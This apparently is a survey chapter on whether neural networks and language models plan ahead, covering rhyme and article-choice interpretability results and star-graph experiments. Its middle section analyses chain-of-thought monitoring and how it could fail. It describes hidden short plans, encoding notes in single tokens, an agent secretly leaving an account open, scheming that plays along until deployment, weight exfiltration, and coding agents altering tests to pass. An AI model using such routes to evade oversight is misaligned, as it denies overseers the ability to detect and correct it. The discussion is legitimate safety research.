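*One Model, Two Roles* (2026) tests a recurrent transformer that applies the same weights in two alternating roles, called L and H. When the researchers limited L's attention to the 5-by-5 area around each square, the network solved only 1.6% of mazes completely, although it still got many individual squares right. Blocking L from attending to that area also nearly eliminated complete solutions. A network that only filled in dead ends should need information only from each square's neighbours, so this one probably does something less local. The test isn't decisive, because the network was trained with unrestricted attention and might have adapted if the limit had been there from the start.

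A large language model that scores well on mazes may not be planning in its activations at all. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze images and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. The models turned each image into a text grid and listed possible paths in their scratchpads, often for thousands of tokens. They gave up when a path was too long to finish within the token limit.

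## Planning inside language models without written steps

When a language model lists possible paths in its scratchpad, people can read its planning. To find out what models plan without writing it down, researchers mostly use much shorter tasks, such as finishing a rhyme, in which a later word restricts the words before it.

### Why a next-token predictor would prepare

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token of existing text. Training scores each prediction separately, but it can still reward a model for thinking further ahead. Later positions can use a transformer's activations from earlier ones, so training can improve a later prediction by changing what the model computes at earlier positions.

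Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as it uses them at position $i$. Training adjusts the weights according to

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the model's current prediction, while those with $j>i$ reward it for computing something now that will help later.

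A model could end up with useful information about later tokens in two ways, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token and stores it for later. In "the product of 12 and 7 is", for instance, it could compute 84 while still predicting "is". With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, but this is also useful later. For example, recognising that a text is French helps it predict both the next word and the words after that.

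To separate the two, they trained some models without the $j>i$ terms. These "myopic" models can still read their earlier activations, but training never rewards them for preparing anything. In one artificial task, a two-layer transformer read a random number $x$ at each position. It usually had to return that number, but occasionally had to return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten positions. Such a small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one per position and store it. When sums came up 1% of the time, the ordinary model's error (scaled for their rarity) was 0.096. The myopic model's was 1.10, little better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model learned to store the values even though about 90% of them are never used at that rate.

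The result was different on real text. A GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Small models seem to rely mostly on breadcrumbs. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size.

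Pre-caching alone is not planning, as the example of Texas and Austin showed. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for choosing words that make later words easier to predict, because the training text continues the same way whatever the model predicts. If the model wrongly expects "a" before "accountant", the next word in the text is still "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may increase it. But pretraining does reward predicting text written by people who plan. The writer of a couplet chooses words that lead up to the rhyme, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can predict those words better.

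### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, finishes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line.

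The researchers re-expressed the model's activations as features, much as Spies and colleagues did with maze-solving transformers. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" by the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end with "habit" and changed the words before it to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The same kind of edit had no effect at any other token.

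They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Some of these lines lead up to the word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which follows a line about moonlight. Others barely do, such as the one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% includes both kinds, so the share of lines built around the injected word must be lower.

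Suppressing a word the model had chosen itself gives better evidence that it makes plans than injecting a word, which shows that it can follow one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successes. Their work is good evidence that this kind of planning happens, but not of how common it is.

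Having both "rabbit" and "habit" active gives the model alternatives to choose from, as a search would. But Lindsey and colleagues do not report that the model drafts a line for each word and compares them, so the resemblance to search is only partial.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, completed the same couplet without any sign of a plan. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," and suppressing the features for "habit" did not change the earlier words. The researchers think that cues from the sound and the subject combined late in the line to produce the rhyme.

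### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if the same representation causes it to write both a later word (forward planning) and the words that lead up to it (backward planning). The shortest possible case is the choice between "a" and "an". To finish "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model has to write "an" first.

In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate other features that favour "an". A simplified calculation shows how this could decide the article. Let $b$ be the model's default preference for "a" and $p$ the push towards "an" from the planned word, so that

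$$P(\text{an}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(p-b)}}.$$

With an invented default of $b=2$, the result depends on the plan as follows:

| Situation | $p$ | Chance of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong plan for "accountant" | 3 | 73% |
| The same plan, deleted | 0 | 12% |
| Weak plan | 1 | 27% |
| The weak plan, multiplied by five | 5 | 95% |

If the planned word were "bookkeeper", the model would probably write "a" with or without the plan. Consistent with this, Hanna and Ameisen found that deleting the planning features made models fail on "an" examples but hardly affected "a" examples. Multiplying the planning features by five fixed many of the "an" examples that models had failed, while multiplying random features did not help.

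The models' unaided success depended heavily on size:

| Qwen-3 size | Success on "an" examples | Planning features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | None, always "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Partial, rising with size | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14 billion | Above 80% | Many active in both |

Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", smaller models could work out that one dog remained, yet they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They failed to use the number when choosing the verb before it.

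Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model has merely learned that anything to do with "accountant" goes with "an" by strengthening the planning features while holding all the others fixed. Holding the others fixed made the effect much weaker, so most of it passes through the separate features for choosing an article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the larger models also succeed.

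### Do small models plan rhymes?

Qwen-3 rhymes fairly well without planning much of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger models start the second line of a couplet with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark line endings in verse become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line. The model then uses the sound there to produce a rhyming word.

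To test for longer plans, researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. The 14-billion model produced ordinary rhymes about 60% of the time. The researchers then took the second lines written with and without the edit, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the model had not chosen the earlier words in the edited line to lead up to the new rhyme.

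*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, the researchers averaged its activations at the last word of lines ending in each rhyme, then added the difference between the two averages. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme almost as often as they normally rhyme.

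One test for backward planning deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line, so the rest of the second line must have contained clues to it. Steered lines hinted at their new rhyme about as strongly as unsteered lines hinted at the original.

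Maar and colleagues' test is probably more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, who kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which could hide a small contribution from the words themselves. But Maar and colleagues' test can also detect a shared subject. Lines that rhyme with "light" may tend to be about evening, and an average taken over such lines would reflect some of that subject as well as the sound. A second line about evening then makes "night" likely even if the model never planned to write it.

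Maar and colleagues also steered the models' answers to questions, for example from "eye" to "heart", and the models' use of "a" and "an" shifted to match. This happened in all 23 models, which seems to contradict the threshold of 14 billion parameters. However, an edit can shift the odds of an article even in a model that usually gets the article wrong on its own, as in Hanna and Ameisen's 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The steering might also have carried information about the article directly, a shortcut that Hanna and Ameisen checked for by holding other features fixed. The safest reading is that parts of the mechanism exist in small models but become reliable only in larger ones.

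### Readable plans and plans that models use

A model doesn't have to store a rhyme at the line break, because it can look back at the first line. *Where's the Plan?* tests separately whether information about the rhyme is present at the line break and whether the model uses it. The study covers three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Probes at the line break could predict the upcoming rhyme in all three model families, and did so better in larger models. In Gemma-3, a probe at the line break beat one at the next token by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 points in the largest. By this measure alone, planning seems to increase steadily with model size.

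To test use, the researchers turned to activation patching, as in the chess experiments. They copied activations from a prompt ending in "fear", for example, into one ending in "fright", and checked whether the model then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the rate at which this happened when they replaced every layer at one position:

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
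| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B made much use of the activations at the line break when choosing a rhyme. Up to about layer 30 of its 62 layers, the rhyme depended on the activations at the last word, and after that on those at the line break. Five attention heads copied most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only the information these heads copied changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations at the line break in the layer where that had the most effect.

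In the other models, the line break may encode the rhyme only because it attends to the word before it, even if no later computation uses that information. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a similar problem with using a probe to find valid alternatives in a model's activations. The model may have worked out where each option leads, or it may have encoded only how the options are related. The probe may also have learned to reconstruct the answer on its own.

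The rhyme's dependence on the last word before the line break is weaker evidence of planning than it appears. That word's activations contain its sound, which the model needs to produce a rhyme, so replacing them would change the rhyme even if the model chose the rhyming word at the last moment. If replacing the activations at the line break changes the rhyme, that is stronger evidence, because the line break has no sound of its own.

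The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and in Gemma-3 27B the best single-layer rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. It also measured only the final rhyme, so it did not test whether the words before it led up to it. Maar and colleagues partly address this. In their experiments, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma-3 27B and the older Gemma-2 9B, where it also changed the words before the rhyme. Size is evidently not the only factor, since Gemma-2 9B uses the line break and a Llama model nearly eight times as large does not.

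### How far ahead the plans reach

The longest of these plans cover about one line of verse. In the couplets used for *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicted exact tokens less accurately the further ahead those tokens were, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. A probe for exact words could easily miss a vaguer plan, such as the subject of the next paragraph, so these results don't rule out planning further ahead.

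The effect on the words in between is usually even shorter. Maar and colleagues examined four couplets in Gemma-2 9B where steering had changed the second line. The edited and original versions first differed only two to five words from the end, where, for example, "every trick" became "sun and rain". Two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference between the versions. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout, but usually had an effect only late in the second.

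Hanna and Ameisen found similarly short plans in Qwen-3. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active early enough to help produce "in the night". When the researchers activated these features while models continued children's stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

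How many tokens ahead a model plans is also different from how many steps its plan contains. A model that selects a rhyme eight tokens early has worked out one future word, while a Sokoban plan of eight pushes contains eight actions, each of which depends on those before it. Rhyming therefore doesn't show how many dependent steps a language model can work out without writing them down.

### Two planning abilities

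Problems with explicit actions and goals are closer to the kind of planning Sokoban requires. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models on 1,040 such problems, split equally among eight question types. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or while keeping notes in files. The experiment mostly measured scores rather than activations, but the direct answers show what the models can do without writing.

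Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether a single planning ability could explain the scores. They compared statistical models with one to four abilities, and the best balance of accuracy and simplicity came from one in which a language model needs two abilities at once:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the language model's abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the demands of the question, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first number rises from 0.6 to 0.95 while the second stays at 0.1, the chance of success rises only from 6% to 9.5%.

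Operational reasoning covers which actions are possible now and what each would change, such as where a box ends up after a push. Structural enumeration covers which states can be reached by any sequence of actions and what every solution must pass through, such as whether a box can get to a target at all. Operational reasoning improved with model size and with written reasoning. Structural enumeration barely changed as models grew, and neither written reasoning nor notes improved it.

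The clearest support comes from giving Qwen3.5-27B a list it seems unable to produce itself. On questions about which facts can become true, the model scored 56.9% with written reasoning alone and 70.0% when it also received a complete list of what was reachable. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem incorrectly or made mistakes in the enumeration.

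Other results fit this account less well. The complete list did not improve scores on landmarks, the facts that must be true at some point in every solution, but a general-purpose memory aid raised them by about 12 points. Huang and colleagues also point out that structural questions become much easier in a yes-or-no format. On the hardest kind, accuracy rose from 3% to about 63%, but guessing alone would give 50%. The evidence that planning scores depend on more than one ability is fairly strong, but it is less certain what the second ability is.

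These models, too, had information they did not fully use. A probe on their activations correctly judged whether a proposed answer was valid 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. The probe did best on questions about the result of an action, and much worse on most of the structural ones. Better prompting might therefore bring out more of the operational ability, but there may be little structural ability to bring out. Huang and colleagues tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial systems, so structural ability may yet improve at larger sizes or with different training.

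## The argument for confining planning to the scratchpad

If a language model can plan only a few steps ahead in its activations, it has to write something down to plan further, and people can read what it writes. Several safety researchers hope to catch harmful plans this way. Most of them started with reasoning in general rather than planning, and the argument about planning draws on several of their texts.

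### From visible thoughts to visible plans

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of a dataset of "visible thoughts", and $1 million more to anyone who showed they could build it at scale (MIRI, 2021). The dataset would consist of text adventures whose writers also wrote down the thinking behind the story. MIRI wanted to test whether training on such data would make language models easier to understand. According to *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement*, people could then watch a model think about its output, and edit the thoughts to check that the output changed sensibly. MIRI later closed the project, which *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) describes as relatively promising but always a long shot.

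In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed in *Externalized Reasoning Oversight* that developers should make a model reason in readable text instead of in activations alone (externalised reasoning), and then oversee that reasoning. The proposal requires tests of whether the text really leads to the answer, models that pass those tests, and tools that check the text for signs of deception or power-seeking. A developer could make a model depend more on its text by giving it fewer layers. A developer could also have a second network guess the answer from the model's activations halfway through its reasoning, and train the model so that these guesses fail. The proposal covers all kinds of reasoning and does not single out planning.

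*By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight*, by the safety researcher Fabien Roger, is an early text that connects readable writing with planning specifically. Roger argues that planning to deceive people and take control requires more operations in a row than one forward pass allows. He therefore expected models of about human level to be too weak to plan a deception without putting relevant information in the scratchpad. They would be like an adult trying to deceive five-year-olds who can read the adult's every thought. Roger was predicting what models would do by default, and did not propose training them to plan in text. He also warned that reinforcement learning from human ratings could teach them to hide information in their writing.

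Roger developed the idea in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*. His three hypotheses are that the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive work will have language models at their core, that a single forward pass won't be enough for these models to find an effective plan to defeat humanity, and that they will solve complex tasks by writing English. He calls the hypotheses likely, by which he means about a 20% chance, assuming that such systems arrive before 2030.

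The idea reached the leading AI companies with *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper recommends that developers measure how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's scratchpad, and consider the results when deciding what to train and release. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the paper, Korbak said that agents will need to externalise their plans to complete them. Viswanathan describes the same hope, that a model would have to reason about its plans in its scratchpad to scheme effectively. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes designing networks to put more of their reasoning into text.

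### The four premises

Written out for planning, the argument has four premises:

1. Without writing, a language model can plan only a few steps ahead.
2. Training can make it do its longer planning in text.
3. The text shows the plan that the model follows.
4. Plans short enough to stay hidden are not dangerous.

The case for premise 1 begins with the design of a transformer. During a pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. A later position can use what earlier positions computed, but only from layers below the one reading it, so this does not lengthen the chain of computation. The top layer's results can return to the bottom layer only through the token the model writes. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it gets 96 sequential steps for one token and up to 96,000 for a thousand tokens.

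Roger compares this with people, who may need minutes, or more than 100,000 neuron firings in a row, to devise a complicated deception. He doubts that even 2,000 layers, his upper limit for models built before 2030, would be enough to plan how to defeat humanity. His doubt is mostly a judgement, because nobody knows how many layers a planning step takes. Leela can look about five moves ahead in chess with only 15 layers. The limit on planning also differs between tasks, since Hanna and Ameisen expect larger models to learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the tasks that are common in their training data.

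Reasoning models already provide some support for premise 2, since developers train them to work at length in text before they answer. Premise 3 is less secure. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Lanham, 2023) reports that language models sometimes answer without using the reasoning they have written, depending on the task and model size.

### Weak and strong confinement

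Planning could be confined to the scratchpad in a weak or a strong sense. Under weak confinement, a model can't make a long plan without using the scratchpad. Under strong confinement, it does no planning outside the scratchpad.

If unwritten plans are always short, weak confinement follows almost immediately, because a model with a long plan must have written some of it. Premise 2 helps keep this true as models improve, since developers who can get long plans through text have less reason to adopt designs that make long plans without it. Premise 3 makes weak confinement useful to an overseer, because a model might need its text and still write it in a way that nobody else can follow. Weak confinement leaves short plans hidden, so the argument also needs the claim that short plans are harmless, though that claim supports neither kind of confinement.

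None of the premises establishes strong confinement, and the first assumes that models do plan a little without writing. To establish strong confinement, the second premise would have to be that training also eliminates short unwritten plans. Current models are far from this. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" internally before it wrote the line leading up to it, and Qwen-3 wrote "an" because it planned to write "accountant". Training a model not to plan this way would probably make it write worse without making anyone safer. An overseer also couldn't verify strong confinement by reading scratchpads, since a scratchpad can't show that no planning took place elsewhere.

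Lanham and Roger disagree about how much the written reasoning has to contain. Lanham wanted it to include every important step and to be what produces the answer. Roger thinks developers can safely ignore both requirements if models can't find deceptive plans in a single forward pass, because whatever a model leaves out would then be too simple to matter. Roger's version is easier to achieve, but it relies much more on the claim that short plans are harmless.

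### What a 20-step plan leaves on the page

Suppose a forward pass can cover five planning steps, where each step is an action whose result the later steps depend on. To plan 20 steps, the model works out the first five and writes down where they lead. The next pass reads this note and continues to step ten, and another continues to step 15. The fourth pass reaches step 20 and can act on the result without writing anything more. In general, a plan of $L$ steps needs at least

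$$n = \left\lceil \frac{L}{d} \right\rceil - 1$$

written notes if each pass can cover $d$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Steps covered by one pass | Notes for a 4-step plan | Notes for a 20-step plan | Notes for a 100-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The 20-step plan therefore requires at least three written notes, while a four-step plan requires none and can stay hidden. These minimums assume the model follows one line of action without mistakes. A model that compares alternatives or has to backtrack from a dead end would need to write more.

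An overseer who reads the three notes learns what the model expects after 5, 10 and 15 steps, but not necessarily any of the 20 actions. The notes could also be very short. A single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can distinguish 50,000 situations, so a model that used tokens as a code might need only one per note. Korbak and colleagues accept that this is possible, but point out that pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use words much as people do.

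The table also shows how the argument could fail as models improve. If a later model can plan 20 steps in one forward pass, the 20-step plan will no longer appear in the scratchpad, even if nobody trained the model to hide anything.

A model that acts in the world can also avoid writing out a long plan by planning four steps, carrying them out, looking at the result and planning four more. An agent that edits files, for example, can see its progress in the files, so it doesn't need to keep notes in its scratchpad. This works only if the early steps don't ruin the later ones. A Sokoban player who planned this way would fall into the corridor traps. A series of short hidden plans can therefore get through a long task when mistakes are reversible, but is much less likely to succeed when they aren't.

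### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its scratchpad. The model can't complete some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and on others it tends to write it out even though it doesn't need to.

A coding agent that has to make a program pass a test might alter the test instead of fixing the program. This takes very little planning, yet models that cheat in such ways often state their intention in the scratchpad first, with remarks like "Let's hack". An overseer can catch them, but only because they happen to write their intention down. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on this habit and how much on models needing to write out their reasoning.

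Weak confinement depends on a model needing to write. A tendency to write out even short plans could produce something close to strong confinement in practice, but only while the tendency lasted. A model might stop once it learned that people were monitoring its scratchpad, or if training penalised long scratchpads. The tendency does seem fairly persistent at present. Korbak says in his talk that models are often unable to keep information out of their scratchpads even when instructed to.

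Whether a model needs to write to do a task also affects what an overseer can conclude from a scratchpad with nothing suspicious in it. Such a scratchpad is weak evidence that the model had no harmful plan if it could have done the task without writing. If the task was too hard for that, the scratchpad must contain some of the reasoning the model used. Researchers can check which case applies by preventing the model from writing and seeing whether it still succeeds. Korbak and colleagues recommend tests of this kind.

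However, a model that needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task may not need to write out the harmful part. Suppose an agent has to move a company's records to a new system in 20 steps. It writes an honest plan for all 20, but when it closes the old accounts, it leaves one open for its own later use. The agent needed the written plan to do the migration, but it could decide to leave the account open without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, a scratchpad might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

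### Are short plans harmless?

Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms probably require difficult reasoning, especially when a model has to plan ahead and avoid detection, as it would to sabotage a project or copy its own weights to another computer. But they leave open whether this is true in general, and they expect more exceptions as people entrust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. An agent with permission to delete a hospital's backups could do damage without a clever plan.

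Garriga-Alonso raised a different doubt in an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. He had come to think that scheming, in which a model hides its intentions from its developers or users, might be much more reactive than he had assumed. He had thought a scheming model would have to predict several futures in detail and judge how good each was for its goals. But a model that wants something may realise that it won't get it unless it appears aligned, and so do whatever seems aligned at the moment. That takes two or three steps of reasoning, well within the five-step limit in the example.

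Filan replied that this describes a model in training, which only has to play along because nothing else would be useful yet. Once people deploy the model and monitor it, it has to get around them to carry out its real plan, and that may take a lot of planning. Garriga-Alonso agreed, provided that the safeguards are complicated enough and many things have to go right.

Filan's reply seems right, but it isn't enough to support premise 4 as stated. Playing along in training does no direct harm, but it can help a dangerous model pass its tests and be deployed. It is still plausible that a model can't get past a particular set of safeguards using only short plans, though even this narrower claim could be false if the safeguards are weak. Developers have some influence over whether it is true. If a failed attempt gets the model shut down, the model can't proceed by trial and error and, somewhat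 like a Sokoban player, has to look far ahead before making an irreversible move.

Roger considers whether a model could take over without planning, by following learned heuristics. He thinks training is unlikely to produce the right heuristics, because a model earns no reward for completing the first 1% of a takeover. But he also gives a good reason to doubt this view, which is that an AI radically better than people at hacking or manipulation might succeed with a very crude plan, perhaps no better than the plot of a science-fiction story written by GPT-2.

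His example shows why counting steps can mislead. Breaking into a server might take a novice fifty decisions, but a sufficiently skilled model could do it as one familiar action. A hidden plan of four such actions would accomplish far more than four of the novice's steps. Short plans therefore become more dangerous as a model becomes more skilled, even if the number of steps it can plan without writing stays the same.

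An overseer could also read a plan without recognising that it is dangerous. An AI could write out its full plan to build a new kind of power plant, never consider the effects on people nearby, and cause a disaster. The overseer would have to predict those effects from the plan, which may be harder than spotting a statement of bad intent.

### Reading plans from activations instead

The main alternative is to look for plans directly in the activations, which could detect short plans and doesn't depend on what the model writes. Garriga-Alonso suggested in his 2023 talk that a network might contain several candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it serves the network's objective, and that probes could find them.

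In the interview with Filan, Garriga-Alonso explained why this might work even if researchers didn't understand most of the network, including how it represents the future or why it ranks one outcome above another. They would look for places where it computes several numbers and acts on the best one. There might be thousands of these, but by cataloguing them, researchers could perhaps tell when the network predicts a large reward, or set the numbers to zero to stop it from pursuing long-term goals. Garriga-Alonso thought it would be hard even for a very intelligent model to rearrange its own internals to escape detection. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a similar long-term aim at FAR AI, which is to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals and modify them.

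Filan pointed out that choosing the action with the highest score doesn't imply a long-term goal, since a person who likes waving his left arm could give a high score to any action that involves waving it. Garriga-Alonso answered that networks would probably handle most short-term goals with stored skills instead of explicit comparisons, but he accepted that some of these goals would show up in the search.

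The Sokoban network presents a more practical difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that people can understand its mechanisms in familiar terms, the most encouraging result for this strategy so far. But the mechanisms look little like the ones Garriga-Alonso had described. The network handles each box separately, and each layer has its own plan and its own values, so a tool designed to find one central comparison of complete plans would probably miss them. The plans that Bush and colleagues read from their network also contained mistakes, perhaps because the network was still evaluating variations. A researcher can check those plans by letting the level play out, but waiting to see what happens is a poor way to check a plan to deceive someone.

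Planning is even harder to detect in language models. If they learn planning piecemeal, as Hanna and Ameisen expect, a tool that finds planned rhymes might not find other kinds of plans. Hanna and Ameisen also note that a hidden goal may affect a model's behaviour without producing any particular word that researchers could trace back through the network. *Where's the Plan?* showed that a probe can read information a model never uses, which would cause false alarms in a monitoring system.

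Even so, reading activations would help most with plans too short to need writing down, since scratchpads reveal the least about those. Developers would also need some way of reading activations to verify strong confinement.

### The case for unwritten reasoning

There is also an argument that letting models reason without words could make them better aligned, because of a weakness in how developers train scratchpads. Picking a token is a discrete choice, so training can't send corrections back through the scratchpad as it does through the layers. Developers instead grade the final answer and reinforce whatever reasoning came before a good one. For a task with no exact answer, such as writing a good joke, the grade usually comes from another network trained to imitate human ratings, and the model may learn to fool that network.

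If the model carried activations instead of words from one forward pass to the next, gradients could flow back through the whole chain. Developers could then train the model on examples of good answers, directly adjusting its reasoning to make those answers more likely, without using a grader that the model could fool.

The benefit is limited. Developers can pursue the same aim with ordinary scratchpads by reinforcing reasoning that makes a known good answer more probable, though this is less efficient. The method also works poorly for some tasks, such as writing jokes, because there are countless good jokes and the model cannot work out by reasoning which one is in the dataset. Agents that act over many steps would probably still need reinforcement learning.

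More importantly, a model can give good answers while having bad aims. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things could both match the examples of good behaviour. With a readable scratchpad, the agent might at least mention which it is seeking. A language model that carried its activations forward would also no longer have the limit that premise 1 relies on. Like the Sokoban networks, it could keep extending and repairing a plan from one pass to the next without writing any of it down.

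## How many steps a model can plan without writing

The first premise of the confinement argument is that a language model can plan only a few steps ahead without writing. Researchers can't test this with rhymes, so they need a problem that takes a known number of steps and can't be solved by skipping any.

### Star graphs

A star graph has a source point in the middle and several branches of equal length. The model receives a list of connections in random order, the source, and a target at the end of one branch. It has to name the first point on the way to the target. This small example has three branches of three points each:

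3–8, 9–4, 7–6, 2–8, 1–9, 5–10, 7–3, 6–5, 4–7

The source is 7 and the target is 2. Since 7 connects to 3, 4 and 6, the answer must be one of those. The easiest way to find it is to work back from the target. The target connects only to 8, and the only other connection from 8 is to 3, which connects to the source, so the answer is 3.

Nothing near the source reveals the answer. Points 3, 4 and 6 each appear in exactly two connections, the branches are equally long, and the numbers are random labels. The candidates differ only in what lies at the far end of their branches, so a model that doesn't trace a whole branch can only guess, and will be right a third of the time. If the branches had only two points, the answer would always be the point next to the target, which a model could find without looking further. The shortest useful branch therefore has three points, which counts as three steps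 (2 to 8, 8 to 3, and 3 to 7).

These are about the easiest planning steps possible. Each one only requires looking up an entry in a fixed list, and dead-end filling would solve the whole graph. The task measures how many dependent steps a model can chain together, but not whether it can predict the results of its actions.

### Two opposite results

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the task and reported that models failed it completely. They trained models in the standard way to write the whole path from source to target, predicting each point from the correct path so far. In the example, a model that sees "7, 3" can find 8 by looking up the other connection of 3, and can then find 2 the same way. Only the choice of 3 requires looking ahead. Once the model has learned the lookup, it learns nothing more about that choice from the later points.

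Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The failure occurred in both transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Models trained to predict several points at once, without seeing the earlier ones, succeeded in some settings.

Failing to learn a plan is different from making mistakes while carrying one out, which is the more familiar worry about long answers. A model that gets 1% of tokens wrong has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, even if it has learned a good plan. A program that checks the model's work and backtracks could correct those mistakes, but it could not help a model that never learned which branch to take.

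In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) got a much better result from a transformer with only six layers. The model again had to name the next point on the way to a goal, but the graphs had up to 41 points and more varied shapes. They trained it on 883 million examples, spread evenly over problems that required looking one to 20 steps ahead. It then solved new problems of all these depths almost perfectly.

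Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems was essential. Ordinary random graphs usually require only one or two steps of look-ahead, and a model trained on them did badly even on problems that required five. A model trained on problems of up to 12 steps could also solve problems of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

Saparov and colleagues also found how the model succeeds. For each point, the model stores a record of other points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these records. Take a chain of eight steps from A to I. At first, A's record contains only B. One layer adds B's record, which contains C. The next layer adds C's record, which by then extends to E, and a third adds E's, which extends to I. Since the records can double in length at every layer, six layers could in principle cover 64 steps.

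### Layers are not steps

This undermines a simple argument for premise 1, because a model with 96 layers isn't necessarily limited to 96 planning steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least three, can look ahead by

$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps in a graph. That is 33 steps for eight layers and 4,097 for 15.

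The formula describes what some set of weights could do, but training may never find those weights. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training succeeds only for a two-layer model that learns from written search traces.

Doubling also requires the model to store a record for every point before it has computed which ones matter. That is feasible for 41 points, but not for every position that could arise in a game of Sokoban. When Saparov and colleagues increased the maximum number of points in their graphs, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the models larger didn't reliably help. Larger graphs were also difficult for models that could write out their search.

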